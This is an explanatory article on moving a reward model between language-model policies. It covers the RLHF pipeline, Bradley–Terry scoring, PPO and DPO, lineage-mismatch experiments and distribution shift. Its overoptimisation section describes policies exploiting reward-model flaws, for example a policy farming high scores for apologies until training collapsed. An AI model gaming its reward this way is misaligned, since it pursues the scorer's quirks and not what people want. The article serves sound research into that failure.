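# Moving a reward model to another language model: why it often fails and how to adapt it

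## What a reward model is, and what changes when the policy changes

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human judgements and then use it in place of human judges, because training a chatbot takes far more judgements than a team of people can supply. Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. For any prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over responses, and training shifts that distribution towards responses that score well.

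Training a policy with a reward model that worked for a different policy often brings little or no improvement, mostly because the usual pipeline ties a reward model closely to one particular policy. Reuse is still appealing because it could save money. Many reward models are free to download, while building a new one is expensive, mainly because of the human comparisons it needs.

### The training pipeline

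The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most later work follows the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. That version starts with a pretrained model, GPT-3 in the paper, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the pretrained model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are good answers that contractors wrote for about 13,000 training prompts.

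Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the responses came from the fine-tuned models. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and the reward model was trained on these pairs. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model became the policy. It answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm used the scores to adjust the policy's weights.

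In the textbook form of this pipeline, a single fine-tuned checkpoint (a saved set of weights) generates the responses that people compare, provides the reward model's initial weights, and serves as the policy's starting point. The reward model and the policy therefore match by default.

### From comparisons to scores

Labellers state preferences, not scores, so the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$:

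$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the scores are 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the higher-scoring response. That is close to the rate at which OpenAI's own labellers agreed with one another, 72.6%. Training then minimises the following loss over all pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

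$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the labeller chose the response that scored 2.0, the loss is 0.31 and the update pushes the two scores further apart. If the labeller chose the other response, the loss is 1.31 and the update pushes the scores towards each other, more strongly than in the first case.

Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction and the same loss. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) points out that the zero point can even differ from one prompt to the next without changing any predicted preference. The data determine only the score gap between responses of the kinds that labellers compared. The network still returns a number for a response unlike any of those, but no comparison supports that number.

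A reward model's predictions are rough even on data similar to its training data. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second generation of open models, tested a helpfulness reward model on held-out comparisons from Meta's own annotators. The reward model scored the preferred response higher in 63.2% of all pairs, and in 80.7% of pairs where the annotator marked one response as significantly better.

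### Building a scorer out of a language model

A reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes a vector at each token (a word or a piece of one). In an ordinary language model, the last layer, called the unembedding matrix, converts that vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and those numbers give the probabilities of the next token. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models, describes the change as replacing a $d_{\text{model}} \times |V|$ matrix with a $d_{\text{model}} \times 1$ matrix, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the length of the vector and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The usual implementation, with code in Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, reads the score at the last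 token because the network has processed the whole prompt and response by then.

The new layer starts untrained. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces an early OpenAI experiment on summarisation, its initial weights are small random values. If the vector has 4,096 entries, the layer adds only about 4,096 weights to a network that may have billions. The other weights come from an existing checkpoint, called the starting model. Training on comparisons then adjusts the old and new weights together.

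*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark study led by the Allen Institute for AI, says it is standard practice to start a project's first reward model from the supervised fine-tuned model. Later ones can start from an improved reward model or policy. Starting from the fine-tuned model is convenient because it already handles the chat format. *Llama 2* gives a more substantive reason for starting from the chat model's checkpoint, which is that the reward model then has the same knowledge as the chat model. If the policy can produce a specific claim that the reward model cannot check, an invented claim may score as well as a true one, and training will favour hallucination.

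How much this matters is less settled than the convention suggests. The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes a reward model built from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Its appendix reports that the final reward model instead started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons", and that starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results. All of these starting models were versions of GPT-3, so the comparison provides little evidence about reward models from a different family.

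Another design, the generative reward model, keeps the language model's output layer and writes a judgement in words, from which developers extract a score or ranking.

### Three uses of one scorer

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues used N = 16. The policy's weights don't change, so every candidate is an ordinary sample from the policy, and only the order of the scores matters. *Llama 2* also fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring responses, a method researchers call rejection sampling.

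Policy-gradient training goes further and changes the policy's weights to raise its expected score. Left alone, that would reward any quirk of the scorer, so the objective includes a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In practice, the training code subtracts $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ from each response's score. If the policy is 22,000 times as likely as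 the reference to write a response, the logarithm is about 10, and at InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 the response's score drops by 0.2.

*Direct Preference Optimization* explains the penalty as a way to keep the policy from straying too far from the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. This assumes that the reward model is accurate around $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the textbook pipeline it should be, because labellers compared responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When the reward model was built for another language model, nobody has checked this assumption, and the penalty may be holding the policy in a region where the scores are inaccurate.

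The objective also has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the reference policy, reweighted by the scores. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response that leads another by one point gains a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, in relative odds. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Malik and colleagues used, the factor is about 485 million. A run of a few hundred updates need not come anywhere near this optimum. Still, the formula shows that the result of training depends on the scorer and the reference policy together: put in a different $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the same scores lead somewhere else.

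Policy-gradient algorithms move towards this optimum by sampling responses, scoring them, and making those that score higher than expected more likely. They differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second large network, the value model, to predict the reward, and limits the size of each update. InstructGPT's value model began as a copy of the reward model.
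- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) does without a value model. It draws several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average score of the others. If four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the best one gets a credit of 2.0 − 0.67 = 1.33.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also compares responses within a group, and in its usual form divides by the spread of the group's scores.

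In all of these methods, the size of the gaps between scores can affect the update, whereas best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Earlier scores have also changed the policy that generates the responses.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the sampling loop. Rearranging the exact solution expresses the reward in terms of the policy, and when two responses to one prompt go into the Bradley–Terry formula, the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected responses:

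$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss contains no reward model. A person or program must still mark one response in each pair as chosen, and a reward model can do this. In the DPO paper's experiment with film reviews, an automatic sentiment classifier labelled the pairs. A reward model used this way contributes only the order of each pair, so the size of its scores doesn't matter, but a poor one does harm by labelling pairs wrongly.

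### What "transfer" can mean

People who ask whether a reward model transfers may have any of three changes in mind.

The policy may drift during training, even if the reward model matched it perfectly at the start. Training changes the policy's responses, so the reward model eventually scores text that differs from the text labellers compared. This difference between training data and later inputs is called distribution shift. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when this happens. Meta therefore collected human comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones on the latest chat model before each new round of tuning, through five successive versions.

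A different policy can also replace the old one while the reward model stays the same. This happens when a developer downloads a public reward model instead of training one, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists as an ordinary first step of RLHF. The mismatch is then present from the first update. Training can still work. OpenAI used a single reward model of 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT policies of every size, up to 175 billion, but those policies shared a pretraining family, a fine-tuning recipe and a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). Across families, even the tokenizer can be an obstacle, and Malik and colleagues left reward models with a different tokenizer out of their PPO experiments because of the engineering involved. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that trains one policy efficiently can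 train another very slowly, and Malik and colleagues found cases where a mismatched reward model brought little or no gain.

The third change is to the scorer. A developer keeps the comparisons but trains a new reward model on them from a different starting model, perhaps because the new policy comes from a different family. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different pretrained models differed in the values they favoured even when the source and quantity of the preference data were held fixed.

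So a reward model can be a poor fit for a policy because of its data, its starting model, or both. The fit of the data depends on whether the compared responses are on-policy, meaning sampled from the policy now in training, or off-policy, meaning from any other source. The fit of the starting model depends on its lineage, the chain of checkpoints from which it descends. Two models share a lineage when they come from the same post-training branch. A common pretrained ancestor is not enough. For example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model, and Tulu 3 8B SFT, the Allen Institute's fine-tuned model, both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base but belong to different lineages.

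| | Comparisons of the new policy's responses | Comparisons of other models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting model from the policy's lineage** | The textbook pipeline | A scorer built from the policy's checkpoint but trained on a public preference dataset |
| **Starting model from another lineage** | An older scorer retrained on fresh comparisons | A downloaded scorer used as it is |

The experiments of Malik and colleagues include both kinds of partial mismatch. Their policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, but some of their reward models started from Llama Instruct. Others were trained only on the Skywork preference mix, drawn from existing public datasets, and then scored answers to prompts from the Tulu mix. This second mismatch involves prompts as well as responses, so it is broader than the one in the table's off-policy column. In a separate test, reward models tended to rank text from their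 own starting model's family higher than other reward models did, even when the comparison included only reward models with the same training data.

Developers can sometimes close the data gap by changing the policy. In the dialogue experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the compared responses came from an unknown language model, so the researchers could not start from the checkpoint that wrote them. They first fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses, which moved the reference policy towards the data. Doing the same before using a borrowed reward model would bring the policy's responses closer to the ones the reward model learned from, but it would not change the language model it was built from.

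## Reusing a reward model unchanged: what controlled comparisons found

The cleanest way to measure the effect of reusing a reward model is to keep one policy fixed, train it repeatedly with different reward models, and compare the results. Malik and colleagues did this with 17 reward models to test whether their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicts how useful a reward model will be. Benchmark scores predicted the results of best-of-N sampling well but were misleading for PPO. The three reward models with the highest scores improved the policy far less than many lower-scoring ones did, and all three came from a different lineage from the policy.

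### The benchmark and the reward models

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model scores four responses, one right and three wrong, and earns a point if it scores the right one highest, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and the researchers checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models.

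The prompts cover six domains: factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), and "ties". A tie is a question with several right answers, like naming a colour of the rainbow. For ties, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The responses come from twenty models, partly because reward models tend to favour text from their starting model's family.

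Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the starting model, the learning rate (the size of each training step), the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the comparisons. The comparisons came from the Tulu preference mix, which has about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mix, which has 80,000 pairs. Some of the responses in the Tulu mix came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model that later served as the policy.

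Benchmark scores differed clearly depending on the starting model. With both datasets combined, the best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, compared with 68.2 for Tulu 3 8B SFT and 64.9 for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B Base.

### Ranking the policy's responses

For best-of-N sampling, that choice would have been correct. Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt in a set drawn from seven tests, which included mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then ranked the same responses, and the researchers graded the top-ranked one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average grade of its top-ranked responses was 0.87.

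The researchers picked a fairly weak policy because stronger models got so many of the 16 responses right that the reward model's choice of response revealed little about the reward model.

The Llama Instruct reward models did especially well in this test. The three that Malik and colleagues later used for PPO averaged 54.7 to 56.4, while none of the Tulu-based ones in the PPO experiment averaged above 53.8. So the mismatched reward models could rank the Tulu policy's responses, at least those it wrote before further training, and a simple inability to tell its good answers from its bad ones doesn't explain what went wrong in PPO.

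### Training the policy with PPO

All PPO runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used prompts from the Tulu preference mix. The learning rate was $3 \times 10^{-7}$ with linear decay, and the KL penalty $\beta$ was 0.05. Malik and colleagues tested the trained policies on nine benchmarks from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite. For each reward model, they tried several settings and reported the best checkpoint.

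The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. Tulu 3 8B DPO, an existing model trained with DPO on the Tulu preference mix, averaged 60.3, which gives a rough target for a successful run.

| Reward model's relation to the policy | Starting model | Comparisons | Learning rate, epochs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage | Tulu 8B RL | Both mixes | 1e-6, 2 | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
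| Same lineage | Tulu 8B SFT | Both mixes | 3e-6, 1 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same lineage | Tulu 8B RL | Both mixes | 1e-6, 1 | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Same lineage | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Same lineage | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 1e-6, 2 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Same lineage | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 1e-6, 3 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Same lineage | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
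| Same lineage | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 2e-5, 1 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same lineage | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 2e-5, 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same lineage, flipped labels | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 2e-5, 1 | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Same lineage, flipped labels | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 1e-6, 1 | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Same lineage, flipped labels | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Other lineage | Llama 8B Instruct | Both mixes | 3e-6, 1 | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
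| Other lineage | Llama 8B Instruct | Both mixes | 3e-6, 1 | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Other lineage | Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Same lineage, other prompts | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 3e-6, 2 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Same lineage, other prompts | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 3e-6, 1 | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so their numbers are comparable only within a column.

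The nine reward models in the first group brought the policy's score to between 59.5 and 60.7, with a mean of 60.1. Their benchmark accuracy hardly mattered, since the one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark did as well as the one that scored 68.7. The three Llama Instruct reward models brought the policy's score to between 54.5 and 56.4, with a mean of 55.6, about a quarter of the first group's gain. The best of these three did no better than a reward model trained on data in which the researchers had deliberately flipped preferences.

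The policy scored 57.0 and 58.5 with the two reward models trained only on prompts from the Skywork mix, so a matching starting model didn't guarantee the full gain either.

Some rows differ only in the starting model, so they allow a tighter comparison. With both mixes, a learning rate of 3e-6 and one epoch, the Tulu-based reward model led to a score of 60.4 and the two Llama-based ones to 54.5 and 55.8. With the Tulu mix alone and the same settings, the Tulu-based ones led to 59.5 and 60.3 and the Llama-based one to 56.4. Starting from Llama instead of Tulu therefore lowered the score by about 3 to 6 points. Scores from reward models with identical listed settings differed by 0.8 points in one case and 1.3 in another, so ordinary variation between runs is probably too small to explain the loss.

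Malik and colleagues call the first group "on policy" based on the model each reward model started from. The term usually refers to training on the policy's own responses, which would give a different grouping. The Tulu mix contains some of those responses, so all three Llama-based reward models learned partly from on-policy data and still did badly.

Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also share a pretrained model, so a common base was not enough for a reward model to succeed. The reward model did not have to start from the policy's exact checkpoint, however, since two of the nine successful ones started from Tulu 8B RL, a later checkpoint on the policy's branch.

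### Copying the recipe

For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model instead of reusing its checkpoint. This means applying the same training data and settings to a starting model from their own policy's lineage.

For example, the reward model in the table with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, used both preference mixes, a learning rate of 3e-6 and one epoch. Training Tulu 3 8B SFT with the same recipe produced a reward model that scored 5 points lower on the benchmark, but the policy trained with it scored 5.9 points higher.

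The recipe also has to suit the new policy's prompts. On Tulu 3 8B SFT, one epoch of the Skywork mix led to a score of 58.5, and adding the Tulu mix at the same settings raised it to 60.4. For best-of-N sampling, by contrast, Malik and colleagues consider the benchmark a reasonable guide to picking a ready-made reward model.

### How far the result extends

The experiment involved one policy, one laboratory and three mismatched reward models. If lineage made no difference, the chance that those three would finish below all nine in the first group would be 1 in 220, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But all three started from the same checkpoint, so the result could reflect something particular to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than outside starting models in general.

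The experiment also didn't test reward models from other model families. Every reward model had the policy's tokenizer, which excluded those built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, even though the best of them scored 73.3 on the benchmark. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, the documentation for the Allen Institute's (Ai2's) training code, describes one practical barrier: the program stops with an error if the policy and reward model have vocabularies of different sizes. These runs provide no evidence on whether a more distant starting model would do even worse.

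The averages of 54.5 to 56.4 for the runs with Llama-based reward models come from the best saved checkpoints, which makes the failure more convincing in one respect. If a reward model had helped at first and then done damage, the results should have included the good early checkpoint, unless it fell between two saved ones.

The strength of the KL penalty is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Malik and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that reward models can have very different score ranges. Unless the code rescales the scores first, the same $\beta$ is effectively twice as strong for a reward model whose score gaps are half as large. The researchers repeated the mismatched runs with $\beta = 0.0325$ and the gap remained, but this loosens the penalty by only about a third. A larger difference in scale could still have held the policy back.

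The developer would not have spotted the problem by using a different benchmark. The version of Malik and colleagues' paper that corresponds to their 2026 conference publication keeps the PPO results from the first version and adds scores from other benchmarks. On the original RewardBench, the Llama-based reward models scored 88.6 to 89.3, while the nine successful ones scored 76.2 to 85.9. All three Llama-based models also ranked highest on RM-Bench, another test of reward models.

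### The value model as a rival explanation

The same reward models may also have done well in best-of-N and badly in PPO because only PPO needs a value model. The value model must predict the final score while the response is still incomplete, and a wrong prediction can push an update in the wrong direction.

Suppose the policy is halfway through a response, and its possible endings would score 1.0 on average. It then writes an ending that brings the score to 1.5. An accurate value model estimates 1.0, so the ending is 0.5 better than expected and PPO makes it more likely. If the value model wrongly estimates 2.0, PPO makes the same ending less likely because it appears 0.5 worse than expected, even though the reward model scored it correctly.

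InstructGPT copied its value model's initial weights from its reward model, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a paper on combining the two networks, treats this as the standard approach. If Malik and colleagues did the same, each run with a Llama-based reward model also started with a Llama-based value model, so their experiment changed both models at once. Neither their paper nor the Ai2 documentation specifies where the value model's initial weights came from.

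Lineage plausibly matters here because the right estimate depends on how the policy is likely to finish its response. A network from the policy's own lineage already contains much of that information, because its weights began as the policy's weights or closely related ones. A network built on Llama Instruct contains more information about how Llama Instruct would finish, so its estimates could be worse at the start and take longer to correct.

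It is uncertain how long a bad start lasts. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, a value model copied from an ordinary reward model took 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. Some researchers train the value model before letting it influence the policy. *Privy to the Foil* (2026), a study of PPO on reasoning tasks, did this for 50 steps. If the Llama-based value models became accurate as quickly as the copied one, a long run would have had time to recover, although misdirected early updates might still have done some harm.

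The Skywork results also limit this explanation. Those reward models started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, so a value model copied from them would have had the right lineage, but the policy still scored below 59.5. At least this shortfall must have another cause, perhaps the unfamiliar prompts.

GRPO and RLOO would avoid the problem because they estimate the expected score from the policy's own samples. The RLHF Book attributes the appeal of such methods to their simplicity and lower memory use. Here they would also remove one way for a reward model's lineage to affect training.

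A developer who uses GRPO should therefore be cautious about applying the PPO result. The most informative follow-up would be to repeat the PPO runs, building the value model from Tulu 3 8B SFT every time. If the Llama-based reward models then worked, the value model would have been the problem. If they still failed, the cause would be the scores or how the policy responds to them.

### Choosing training pairs with borrowed reward models

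Reward models from other lineages have improved a policy trained with DPO, a simpler method. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues tested nine public reward models on one policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model picked one response to each prompt as the best. The researchers used each reward model's picks to build a set of chosen and rejected responses, then trained a separate copy of the policy on each set.

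The researchers compared the nine trained policies and three unmodified Llama models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model converted the 12,190 votes into Arena scores, on which a 26-point lead means winning about 54% of head-to-head votes.

| Reward model that chose the pairs | Arena score of the trained policy | Change from the policy before DPO | 95% interval for the score |
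|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | +38 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | +31 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | +26 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | +22 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 | +11 | 1181–1198 |
| None (the policy before DPO) | 1178 | 0 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | −2 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | −5 | 1163–1182 |
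| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | −5 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | −6 | 1163–1180 |

Lineage didn't decide whether a reward model helped the policy here. The most important case for reuse is InternLM2-7B-Reward, which raised the policy's score by 26 points, and the two intervals don't overlap. It belongs to InternLM, a Chinese model family with its own pretraining. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B brought no gain, even though it is built on the same generation and size of Llama as the policy. The 20B reward model in the InternLM2 family didn't help either.

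This is compatible with the PPO failures because the reward models had an easier task. They only had to choose among responses that the policy had already written, much as in best-of-16, where the Llama-based reward models had also done well. DPO then used their choices but not the sizes of their scores, and it involved no value model. The policy also didn't generate new responses for scoring as it changed, so it could not drift towards text that the reward model scored too highly. A reward model that only labels pairs can also process them as plain text with its own tokenizer.

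However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of lineage, because the nine reward models differed in size and training data as well as starting model. A good dataset may have compensated for a poor match. The measures of success also differed. Arena voters judge whole answers and can be swayed by style, while Malik and colleagues averaged benchmark results, so a policy could improve on one measure and not the other.

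In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick and colleagues also used the nine trained policies to find out which tests of a reward model predict its usefulness. They found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies after training. Accuracy on 16,038 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena was a better predictor. Its correlation with the final Arena scores peaked at 0.80 when the researchers focused on each reward model's weakest prompt categories, though nine reward models are a small sample.

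Even this improved benchmark did not identify the reward models that failed in PPO. Malik and colleagues ran its other half, which tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers. The three Llama-based reward models, which had failed, scored 63.7 to 64.6, while the nine that trained the Tulu policy successfully scored no higher than 61.6.

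## When the new policy writes responses the reward model never learned to judge

A reward model's accuracy depends on the responses it scores, and a new policy may write responses that differ from those in the training comparisons in length, layout, vocabulary or typical mistakes. This distribution shift is the first of the three main causes of failure when a developer reuses a reward model.

### Error under a particular policy

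Let $r^*(x,y)$ be a score that would reproduce people's judgements, and $\hat r(x,y)$ the reward model's score, shifted to the same zero point for each prompt. The reward model's error under a policy $\pi$ is then the average squared difference between the two, over prompts from a distribution $\rho$ and responses from $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{Err}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

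The policy is part of the formula, so replacing it changes the error even if the reward model's weights stay the same. Suppose a reward model has an average squared error of 0.1 on short answers and 4 on long ones. If the old policy writes short answers 99% of the time, the overall error is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 4, or about 0.14. If the new policy writes long answers 70% of the time, the error is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 4 = 2.83, about 20 times as large. A developer who tested the reward model only on the old policy's responses would measure an error of about 0.14 and miss the increase.

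A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference in prediction quality between the training distribution and the trained policy's distribution. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the shift between these distributions into a change in the prompts and a change in the responses to a given prompt. Both changes can occur together, and probably did when Malik and colleagues used reward models trained only on the Skywork mix.

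The reward model's error under the new policy equals its error under the old one with each response weighted by $\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$, so a mistake on a response that the new policy writes ten times as often counts ten times as much. Importance weighting uses this relation to correct a reward model. When the new policy writes a response that the old one almost never wrote, the ratio is enormous and the old comparisons provide almost no information about the response's score.

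### How training enlarges the error

Replacing the policy shifts the distribution of responses once, and training then shifts it further, toward responses the reward model overrates. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy reweighted exponentially by the reward model's scores, so, as *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the error after training is an exponentially weighted version of the error under the reference policy. Because the weights depend on the reward model's own scores, overrating a response by one point increases its weight as much as a real one-point improvement would.

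*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this, and the training run collapsed.

The best-known measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained policies against imperfect "proxy" reward models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

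$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and the amount of training data, and the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Larger policies gained less from training but overoptimised by about the same amount as smaller ones, so changing only the policy's size did not make the reward model less reliable. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence.

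*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for these curves also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and found that performance grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ reaches about $\log M$, only more comparisons improve performance, and doubling the useful divergence requires roughly squaring their number.

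These curves measure KL divergence from the policy's own starting point, so a new policy begins at zero. Even there, it may produce responses that the reward model wasn't trained to score, so a KL limit that was safe for the old policy isn't necessarily safe for the new one.

A fixed scorer can stay accurate on a new policy, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B using a judge model's estimates of whether answers were correct as the reward. None of this policy's answers were used to calibrate the judge. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Across 25,600 answers, the judge gave a random correct answer a higher reward than a random wrong one about 95.6% of the time. The run was short, and the questions had definite answers, which makes judging easier than in open-ended chat.

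### Why unlimited comparisons might not help

Collecting more comparisons of the old policy's responses reduces random error in the scores, but even unlimited comparisons might not produce the right scores for a new policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem arises whenever people's preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

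Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt. People prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. These preferences are not circular, and A is the best response, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores can match all three percentages. Under that model, a 90% preference means a score gap of $\ln 9$, or 2.20. The gap between A and C would have to be $2\ln 9$, or 4.39, which means A would beat C 98.8% of the time.

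The scores therefore depend on which pairs the labellers saw:

| Pairs in the training data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Predicted chance that A beats B | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 4.39 | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| A–C and B–C | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0 | 14% | 90% |

With the second dataset, B scores far higher than A because B beats C more convincingly than A does. A policy trained on those scores would learn to write B, even though nine in ten people prefer A.

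A real dataset normally contains all three pairs, but the policy that wrote the responses determines how common each pair is. If a policy writes B 90% of the time and A and C 5% each, the best-fitting scores predict that A beats B 88% of the time. If it writes C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each, the prediction falls to 22%. More data from the same policy would only make these numbers more precise.

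The proof relies on the fact that the best-fitting scores correctly predict how often each response wins on average against the policy's other responses, even if they are wrong about individual pairs. The errors cancel out for that mix of opponents. Munos and colleagues then construct a second policy that more often writes one of the opponents for which the prediction was wrong. The errors no longer cancel, so the best-fitting scores must change. Munos and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, which also depend on the opponents a player has faced.

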